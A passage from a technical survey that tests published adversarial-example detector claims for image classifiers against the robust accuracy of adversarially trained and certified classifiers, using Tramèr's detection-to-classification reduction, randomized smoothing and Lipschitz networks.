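In 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is false. Tramèr compares these results to one of them, that the method seems to prove something much stronger than its author discusses. None of the detector papers mentions that its method would imply a breakthrough in classification. Many of the detectors are also simple, applying a standard statistical test to a network's features. Other simple approaches to robustness, such as denoising or compressing the image, do not work.

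### What the designers can reply

Adding up the three error rates counts some images twice, which makes the implied accuracy too low. Correcting for this makes the claims harder to believe.

A fairer objection is that many of the figures were never meant as worst-case claims. Ma and colleagues offered LID only as a proof of concept, and Grosse and colleagues conceded that some attacks defeat their detector. Tramèr explains in a footnote that he treats results for fixed attacks as approximations of the worst case. The figures of "at least 99%" and "at least 98%" for the Ma and Grosse papers therefore depend on a reading that the designers did not fully endorse. This objection is a better defence of the designers than of their detectors, because anyone who relies on a detector still needs the worst-case figure. It also applies less to JTLA, since *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous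 Inputs to DNN Classifiers* presents its adaptive attack as a test against an adversary who knows about the defence.

The budgets are also questionable. Some attacks have no fixed budget, so the conversion has to assign one. Feinman and colleagues reported average l2 norms between 0.48 and 3.45 for their attacks on CIFAR-10, and the table lists their detector at 2.7. As with JTLA's norm of 8.9, the implied claim may be stronger than anything they tested.

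### Why a plausible figure can still be wrong

The claim for Roth and colleagues' detector implies a classifier with 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that a trained classifier achieved, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt the claim. A later attack nevertheless reduced both the detection rate and the classifier's accuracy to 0% at the detector's full budget of 8/255.

Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers can expose a false robustness claim only if the claim is implausibly high. A network with no adversarial training may have a true robust accuracy of zero but appear to reach 66% under a weak attack. That figure looks reasonable because good adversarially trained classifiers do reach 66%.

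The outcome also depends on which of a paper's figures one converts. The 66% is consistent with the 71.4% detection rate that Roth and colleagues claimed at 8/255. That rate leaves a false-negative rate of 28.6%, and false alarms and clean errors subtract another five or six points. But they also reported detecting 99% of ordinary PGD attacks at the same budget, with fewer than 1% false alarms. With a clean error of about 5%, those rates would imply a robust accuracy of about 93% at 4/255, 14 points above the baseline. Only the 99% claim would have failed the comparison, although both claims were far from the truth.

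### Newer l-infinity classifiers

The baselines in Tramèr's table date from 2021 or earlier, and classifiers have improved since. The improvement is easy to follow in l-infinity norm on CIFAR-10 because most experimenters allow perturbations of up to 8/255. At that limit, a network from MadryLab's *robustness*, a 2019 software library that includes trained models, has a robust accuracy of 53.3% against 100 steps of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024.

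Papers comparing robust classifiers sometimes omit the best ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks and describes the strongest, at 70.69%, as the state of the art. The CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64%. A critic who took the baseline from either paper might call a detection claim implausible even though an existing classifier already matched it.

A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. The record at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' 74%, is therefore an upper limit on the record at any larger budget. Two detector claims imply robust accuracy above that limit: Lee and colleagues' implies at least 81% at 10/255, and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's at least 80% at 13/255. To match Lee and colleagues' claim, a classifier would have to beat Bartoldson and colleagues'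 network by at least seven points at 8/255, and by more if its accuracy fell between 8/255 and 10/255.

Ma and Liu's claim of at least 96% at 2/255 is harder to assess. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the robust networks in *VanillaBench* classify 82% to 94% of clean images correctly, so none of them could reach 96% at any budget. But *VanillaBench* compares networks at a budget of 8/255. A network trained for 2/255 would probably lose less clean accuracy, so the claim is doubtful but not clearly impossible.

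Newer classifiers such as Bartoldson and colleagues' are also trained on far more images than the detectors were. Tramèr's reduction adds no training data, so the closest comparison is with a classifier trained on the original images alone. The overall record is higher, so using it instead favours the detectors, and a claim that exceeds even that record deserves more suspicion.

### Newer l2 classifiers

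Experimenters usually test CIFAR-10 classifiers at an l2 budget of 0.5. Comparing them with the detectors in the table requires results at budgets from 0.85 to 2.0, which are scarce for recent networks.

The classifier that ranks first at an l2 budget of 0.5 may not be the best at 2.0. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking, uses one budget per norm. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) increased the l2 budget beyond the benchmark's in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

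MadryLab's networks illustrate why. All four have the same architecture and differ in the l2 budget used in training. The table gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, with clean accuracy in the first row:

| Test budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
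| 0.5 | 0.1% | 62.1% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 20.7% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% |

The network trained at 0.5 does better at 0.5 but falls to 5.0% at 2.0, where the network trained at 1.0 still has 18.1%. That 18.1% is nearly twice the 10% that Tramèr gives as the best he knew of, even though MadryLab did not tune its training settings and released its network two years before Rebuffi and co-authors released theirs. The attacks differed slightly, which may account for a few of the eight points between the two figures. The network trained at 1.0 trades accuracy on clean images for robustness, mislabelling 18% of them.

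With these networks, one can check the four l2 claims on CIFAR-10 again. For budgets between those that MadryLab tested, the fourth column draws a straight line between the neighbouring values:

| Detector | Classifier's budget | Tramèr's baseline | MadryLab's network trained at 1.0 | Implied by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 0.85 | 66% | about 57% | at least 90% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 1.35 | 36% | about 40% | at least 43% |
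| Miller and co-authors | 1.45 | 30% | about 37% | at least 75% |
| JTLA | 2.0 | 10% | 18% | at least 56% |

Feinman and colleagues' claim is within about three points of a classifier from 2019. Current training methods would very likely exceed it, so reaching it would no longer be a breakthrough. Carlini and Wagner found the density score useless on CIFAR-10, so this is another plausible figure that was wrong.

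A crude allowance for progress is possible for the other three claims. The l-infinity record at 8/255 rose by about 21 points between MadryLab's network and Bartoldson and colleagues'. If l2 classifiers had gained as much at every budget, the best would now reach about 78% at 0.85, 58% at 1.45 and 39% at 2.0. All three claims would still be at least 12 points higher. Progress at large l2 budgets could have been faster, but training becomes difficult there, and Bhagoji and colleagues could not get it to converge above 1.5 even for two classes.

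Yin and colleagues' claim also fits poorly with their detector's l-infinity results. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 7.8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 7.8/255 \approx 1.70$, so a detector whose robust accuracy with detection is 90% at an l2 budget of 1.7 must have at least 90% at an l-infinity budget of 7.8/255. At 8/255, the better version of their detector had 55% under the original attack and 37% under a corrected one. If these figures describe the same detector, the l2 attack behind the 90% must have missed many adversarial examples.

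Scionis and colleagues propose a baseline that would make such improvised comparisons unnecessary. For each image, they run several attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and keep the smallest one found. The share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than $\epsilon$ is the classifier's measured robust accuracy at $\epsilon$, written $\rho(\epsilon; f)$, so a single set of attacks gives the whole curve. The "defence frontier" is the highest value that any classifier in a collection $\mathcal{M}$ reaches at each budget:

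$$F(\epsilon) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} \rho(\epsilon; f) .$$

A detection claim at $\epsilon$ is surprising if it exceeds $F(\epsilon/2)$. The curves are only as reliable as the attacks, which seem strong. The $\ell_2$ attacks by Scionis and colleagues matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences held out for testing. They used 4,000 passes through the network, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

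These comparisons no longer include MNIST. Scionis and colleagues use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and *VanillaBench* adds CIFAR-100. The 2019 network therefore remains the available l2 baseline for MNIST, with 72% accuracy at an l2 distance of 2.1 and 0% at 4.45. A better MNIST classifier may well be possible, since the digits are far enough apart to permit an accuracy far above 72% at 2.1.

### How the pixel scale affects the comparison for JTLA

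These comparisons assume that JTLA's norms refer to pixels between 0 and 1. If the pixels run from −1 to 1, the budgets halve. The implied classifier then has a robust accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST at a budget of about 2.2 and at least 56% on CIFAR-10 at 1.0, compared with 72% at 2.1 and 52.6% at 1.0 for the trained classifiers. If the pixels are standardised, the budgets shrink to about 1.4 on MNIST and at most 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and the trained classifiers do at least as well at these budgets as in the previous case.

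On either of these scales, JTLA's figures would be within a few points of what adversarially trained classifiers had achieved by 2019, or below it. They would still be surprising for a detector built on a network with no adversarial training, since MadryLab's ordinary network has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 1.0. But they would no longer imply that JTLA provides a way to build a classifier far beyond the state of the art. If the paper stated the pixel range used in its plots, it would be clear which comparison applies.

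### Recent detectors that report too little for a conversion

Some recent papers still report only the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives an AUROC of 98.05% on CIFAR-10 for PGD with an l2 budget of 0.6, the smallest budget tested at which the undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 0.00%. With that AUROC, the smallest sum of FPR and FNR at any threshold could be between 2% and 20%. For a classifier with a clean error of 5%, the implied robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 would then be between 75% and 93%. MadryLab's network trained at 0.5 has 82% at 0.25 and 70% at 0.5, so 75% at 0.3 would be unremarkable, but 93% would be a large advance.

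*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a way to reuse a detector to protect a new classifier. The detector turns the activations at four stages of the network into a small graph and learns which relations between them indicate an attack. A short training phase adjusts the new classifier's activations to suit the old detector. The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, using four attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. The average AUROC was 0.877, and at a fixed threshold the detector classified 70.8% of the images correctly.

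The paper gives no FPR or FNR, but the conversion needs only their sum. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, then

$$\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} = 2 \times (1 - 0.708) = 0.584 .$$

The classifiers' average clean error was 15%, so the implied robust accuracy with detection is about 27% at 8/255. This estimate is rough because the 70.8% is an average over three datasets and four attacks. A proper conversion would use the rates for one dataset and count an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

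The attacks may also be weak. The one-step attack, FGSM, gave the lowest AUROC, 0.836, while an attack with 100 steps gave 0.912. More steps should help an attacker, so the longer attacks probably optimised evasion poorly. They add the classifier's loss and the detector's loss with equal weights, and Bryniarski and colleagues found that attacks that optimise such a sum can waste much of the perturbation budget on one goal.

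*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of inputs, as Grosse and colleagues did in 2017. The test compares a batch with clean reference images on how widely the network's features spread and how much adding random noise to each image changes them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected nearly every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Against PGD adapted to evade it, the test detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty.

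These rates cannot replace 1 − FNR in the conversion, because Tramèr's classifier needs a decision on each image and USAD decides on a whole batch. An attacker who needs only one wrong label can hide the attacked image among clean ones. When Zhou and colleagues mixed ten attacked images with forty clean ones, the test flagged only 35% of the batches, even without an adaptive attack. The method may be useful for noticing that an attack is under way, but no claim made for it can be compared with a robust classifier.

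### A recent detector with enough data for a conversion

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports all the required rates. Its method leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, the verifier, on attacked images. Each training attack tries to alter an image so that the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label, the verifier also gets it wrong, and its activations resemble those of clean images of the wrong class. The verifier learns to label these images correctly. The detector rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label a probability below a threshold, which is set for each class to reject about 5% of clean images.

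For each of three training runs on CIFAR-10, they collected 1,000 attacked images that the classifier gave the chosen wrong label, and counted how many the detector accepted. Three kinds of attack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, each aimed at both networks, got 57% to 58% of the images past the detector. With a clean error of 7.0% and an FPR of 5.6%, the highest of these rates gives

$$1 - (0.070 + 0.056 + 0.575) \approx 0.30 .$$

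The implied classifier has 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% that Rebuffi and co-authors' classifier reached in 2021, so the detector's claim does not require a breakthrough in robust classification.

The same data show that at most about 42% of images withstand the attack, and stronger attacks could only lower that limit. The classifier labels 93% of clean images correctly, at least 96% of the attacks produced the chosen wrong label, and 57% of those passed the detector. MadryLab's 2019 network withstands PGD on 53% of images at 8/255 and never rejects an image, though it labels only 87% of clean images correctly.

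Vashagh and Razavi-Far also directly attacked several older kinds of detection score, including a simplified version of the Mahalanobis distance that Lee and colleagues use. At 8/255, every attacked CIFAR-10 image passed this detector. Its AUROC was 0.55%, which means that it almost always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Lee and colleagues' published results imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 81% at 20/255. The two detectors are not identical, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far's result is strong evidence that the 81% figure is mostly due to the use of a fixed attack.

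The verifier's advantage over the older scores comes from training against adaptive attacks. Without this training, the share of attacks that passed rose from 54% to 99.8%. The protection also depends on the norm used in training. The verifier was trained only on l-infinity attacks, and with an l2 budget of 3.0, 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 passed it, so at most about 7% of images withstood the attack. If JTLA's norms are on the 0-to-1 scale, its results imply that at least 56% of images withstood attack at the larger l2 budget of 4.0, although its network was not trained on attacks at all.

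## What certified classifiers and certified detectors achieve

A better attack can lower a classifier's measured robust accuracy but not its certified accuracy, which rests on proofs. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what robust classifiers can achieve and, by the converse of Tramèr's theorem, on what detectors can achieve at twice the radius. In the l2 norm, the best certificates come from randomized smoothing and from networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

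### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one that labels an image by vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and $p_b$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. A 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen and co-authors guarantees that the vote has the same winner for every image within

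$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$$

of the original, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and 97.7% of the noisy copies of a picture get the label "truck" while 2.3% get "frog". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977) \approx 2$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.023) \approx -2$, the radius is $0.25 \times 4 = 1.0$.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a typical l2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.5 \approx 28$. If an attacker moves the image by an l2 distance of 1, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes can change.

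A program can only estimate the two probabilities from a sample. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_a$ is only 99.93%, which limits the radius to about $3.2\sigma$. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered it from 75.2% to 60.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a way to avoid using one noise level for all images, and reports strong results over a range of radii that no single level can cover.

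Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Hedayatnia and colleagues first remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model. The model's noise estimate is slightly off, so the cleaned image differs from the original. During training, they search for noise that makes the classifier mislabel the cleaned image, then train the classifier on the resulting images.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

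A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its list of logits by more than $L$ times that distance. If the logits move by a distance $d$, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. Let the margin $m(x)$ be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. The label then cannot change within

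$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$, a logit of 2.2 for "truck" and a runner-up of 1.4 for "frog", the radius is $0.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on $L$, but for ordinary networks this bound is far too large. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, and even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.007. Designers therefore use layers that cannot increase any distance, so that $L = 1$. Such networks produce a certificate in a single forward pass (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this work). The certificate is also certain to hold, whereas one from randomized smoothing has a small chance of being wrong.

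*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the strongest network of this type for CIFAR-10. Its layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without changing distances, and shift some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image. Earlier designers spent a lot of computation keeping their matrices orthogonal during training. Hu and colleagues found a way to update them with less computation, which let them train networks with up to 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10.

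### From a certificate to a detector

Tramèr points out that a certified classifier makes his slow detector practical. To withstand perturbations of size up to $\epsilon$, the detector runs the certification procedure on each input at radius $\epsilon/2$. It outputs the classifier's label if certification succeeds and rejects the input otherwise. No image within $\epsilon$ of a correctly certified one can be certified for a wrong label, by the midpoint argument from his converse theorem.

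Dai and colleagues took the best certified results of 2023 from a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 40% at a radius of 1.0 and 20% at 2.0. The rule turns these classifiers into detectors whose robust accuracy with detection is at least 40% at a budget of 2.0 and 20% at 4.0. On MNIST, certified accuracies of 73% at 1.52 and 56% at 2.0 give detectors with at least 73% at 3.04 and 56% at 4.0.

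These detectors reject many clean images because a clean image also needs a certificate to pass. The CIFAR-10 detector for a budget of 2.0 rejects or mislabels 60% of clean images.

With randomized smoothing, the detector also has to certify images that an attacker has chosen. If the chance of falsely certifying an image is up to 0.1%, an attacker who submits a thousand altered images might get one accepted. A designer can use more noisy copies or a stricter confidence level, but these lengthen the running time or shrink the certified radii. Lipschitz networks avoid this problem because their certificates don't depend on random sampling.

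### Certified l2 results from 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers have raised these lower bounds considerably. The table lists results by Hu and colleagues for Lipschitz networks and by Hedayatnia and colleagues for randomized smoothing. The last column gives the budget at which the rule above yields a detector with the same accuracy.

| Images and method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Classifier's clean accuracy | Extra data or models | Detector's budget |
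|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz, 256 million parameters | 0.42 | 43.3% | 85.0% | none | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz, 512 million parameters | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | generated images | 0.28 |
| same network | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% | generated images | 0.56 |
| same network | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% | generated images | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% | pretrained diffusion model | 2.0 |
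| CIFAR-10, smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 2.0 | 27.2% | 60.0% | pretrained diffusion model | 4.0 |
| MNIST, smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 2.0 | 85.6% | 95.0% | pretrained diffusion model | 4.0 |
| same classifier | 2.25 | 82.6% | 95.0% | pretrained diffusion model | 4.5 |

The floor for detectors has risen from 40% to about 47% at a budget of 2.0 on CIFAR-10, and from 56% to about 86% at a budget of 4.0 on MNIST. The smoothing results come from 500 test images per dataset, so the CIFAR-10 figures have a standard error of about two percentage points.

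Lipschitz networks keep much higher clean accuracy, but their published CIFAR-10 radii are small. Both Hu and colleagues and Hedayatnia and colleagues test a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet. The best Lipschitz network certified 22.4% of images at that radius, and smoothing certified 64%. The comparison is rough because the smoothing figure comes from 100 images and a large pretrained classifier.

The Lipschitz results also bear on Tramèr's argument that data limits robustness. Without extra images, enlarging the network raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. When Hu and colleagues added images from a diffusion model, the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at radius 0.42 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%.

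SmoothMix, a 2021 training method for smoothed classifiers, certified 43.2% of MNIST images at a radius of 2.0 with the same noise level. Most of the improvement comes from the diffusion model, which gave 83.0% even with an ordinary pretrained classifier. The MNIST figures need some caution, because the description of the set-up gives no pixel range. If pixels run from −1 to 1, the radius of 2.0 corresponds to 1.0 on the usual scale, where SmoothMix had already reached 92.7%. The floor at a detector budget of 4.0 would then still be the older 56%.

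### A certified detector and a certified classifier compared

Researchers can also directly train a detector for certification. For CIFAR-10 and l-infinity perturbations, Tramèr compares one such detector, by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and co-authors (2021), with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and co-authors (2020).

Training of this kind relies on bound propagation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If every wrong class scores below the correct class throughout the final range, no attack within the budget can change the predicted label.

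These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two inputs $u$ and $v$ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $u + v$ and $u - v$, and the next adds the results. The output is $2u$, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation treats the two intermediate values as independent, each between −2 and 2, so it gives a range of −4 to 4. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes how such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Certified training reduces them by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, calculated from the propagated ranges, which makes the network easier to certify, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound, the loss under the attack that was found.

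Sheikholeslami and co-authors add a "reject" output to the network and train it together with the class outputs. Their robust loss trains the network to either classify a perturbed image correctly or reject it, by scoring each wrong class below the correct class or below "reject". A separate loss trains the network to label clean images correctly, which stops it from rejecting everything.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Classifier's budget | Certified classifier |
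|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The classifier's 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 implies that a detector with 39% at 8/255 exists, and the trained detector reaches 37%. Tramèr takes the close match as support for his thesis that, with current techniques, detectors can withstand perturbations about twice as large as classifiers can.

But he also calls the reduction less meaningful for certified defences, because extra computation clearly helps with certification. Given unlimited time, a program could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget. It might certify an adversarially trained classifier with a measured robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 at close to that accuracy. A fast certified detector with 60% at 8/255 would be a welcome advance in proof methods, but it wouldn't imply that an implausibly robust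 classifier exists.

The match could have another cause. Both networks are certified using bound propagation, so loose bounds may keep both near 35%. Two pairs of figures on one dataset are too few to distinguish this explanation from Tramèr's.

The table also understates what the classifier offers. Bound propagation is fast, so rejecting every input for which the certificate at 4/255 fails already gives a practical detector with 39%, although Tramèr describes the detector implied by the classifier as inefficient and gives speed as the trained detector's advantage. The trained detector's advantage is instead that it can accept clean images it cannot certify. The certificate-based detector rejects all such images, so its clean accuracy is only 39%.

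### Later certified detectors

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gave the trained detector several "reject" outputs, so that it can assign different kinds of perturbed image to different outputs. Adding outputs alone did not work well, so they also had to change the training to make the network use all of them. They report a consistently better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods. That improvement could close a gap of one or two points, but certified classifiers have also improved since 2020, so a fair comparison needs the best current classifier at half the detector's perturbation budget.

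Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, certify detection in l2 norm. If an attack of size $\|\delta\|_2$ changes the label of $x$, the margins before and after it satisfy

$$m(x) + m(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

because the attack has to use up the whole original margin and then build the new one. The detector doesn't know $m(x)$, but it cannot be negative. Rejecting every input with a margin below $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ therefore catches every successful attack within the budget.

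This amounts to rejecting inputs that the network cannot certify at the full $\epsilon$, whereas Tramèr's rule uses $\epsilon/2$. The guarantee is broader because it covers attacks on every clean image, including images that the detector itself would reject. However, the detector also rejects far more clean images. On CIFAR-10, using SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant, it rejected 58.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. For a budget of 1.0, Tramèr's rule would apply the 0.5 threshold and reject 58.5%.

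Zhang and colleagues report that rejecting inputs whose certified radius is below $\epsilon$ gives more false alarms on SortNet than their method does, 86.0% at a budget of 0.5. But the two rules are equivalent, and the difference most likely comes from the constant in the radius formula, so it is weak evidence that their method is better.

Zhang and colleagues also offer detectors for ordinary networks, where no useful bound on $L$ exists. These detectors estimate a local value $L'$ by attacking each input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1, one version caught every attack by the basic iterative method but also rejected 29.5% of clean images. They describe 76.4% of the attacked images as formally certified, meaning that $L'$ was at least as large as the value the proof requires. That value depends on the original clean image, so a user who receives only the attacked image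 cannot check whether $L'$ is large enough.

The 76.4% also depends on the attack, so it is not a floor in the sense used here. When Zhang and colleagues switched to an attack that maximises the margin of the wrong class, the certified share fell to 9.0%, although the detector still caught every attack. A more thorough search for $L'$ raised the share to 98.0%.

By Tramèr's measure, none of these results improves on the robust accuracy already guaranteed for detectors in l2 norm. At a budget of 0.5, the fully certified SortNet detector accepts 41.5% of clean images, so its robust accuracy with detection is at most 41.5%. The 512-million-parameter Lipschitz network, combined with the half-radius rule, gives 68.6% at the larger budget of 0.56.

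### Detection claims beside the certified floor

The certified results provide a second check on the l2 claims in Tramèr's survey. Where Hedayatnia and colleagues did not report a result at the exact radius, the table uses their result at the next larger one, which can only make the lower bound too low.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Radius for a classifier | Certified floor | Claimed |
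|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' LID | MNIST | 4.2 | 2.1 | 82.6% | at least 99% |
| JTLA | MNIST | 8.9 | 4.45 | none | at least 74% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 46.6% | at least 90% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 36.0% | at least 43% |
| Miller and co-authors | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 36.0% | at least 75% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 27.2% | at least 56% |

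Three of these floors exceed the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained baselines in Tramèr's comparison. At a radius of 2.0 on CIFAR-10, Tramèr's baseline was 10% and MadryLab's network reached 18%, but smoothing certifies 27.2%. At 1.45, the baseline was 30% and the floor is 36.0%, though MadryLab's network reached about 37%. At 2.1 on MNIST, the baseline was 72% and the floor is 82.6% if the pixel scale is the usual one. The baselines therefore underestimated the best possible classifier at large l2 budgets. JTLA's claim on CIFAR-10 is about twice what a certified classifier achieves, rather than more than five times the state of the art.

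The LID claim is still well above the floor. To match it, a classifier would need 99% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 2.1, but the smoothed classifier labels only 95.0% of clean digits correctly.

No certified result supports JTLA's MNIST claim as stated. With $\sigma = 1.0$ and 10,000 noisy copies per image, smoothing cannot certify a radius above about 3.2. Certifying a radius of 4.45 would require a $\sigma$ of at least 1.4, and the overlap between digit classes would still limit the result.

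A floor can show that a claim is achievable, but it cannot refute a claim that lies above it, since a better classifier or a better proof may exist. Whether the floors support JTLA's claims depends on the pixel scale of its norms, which is uncertain. The MNIST claim requires a classifier with 74% accuracy at a radius of about 2.2 if pixels run from −1 to 1, or about 1.4 if they are standardised. Smoothing certifies 82.6% at 2.25 and 90.2% at 1.5. If those certified radii are on the 0-to-1 scale, a detector at least as good as JTLA claims to be on MNIST would provably exist. This would not certify JTLA itself, whose network comes with no proof. On CIFAR-10, the radius would be at most 1.0 on either pixel scale, and the floor at 1.0 is 46.6%, about nine points below the claim.
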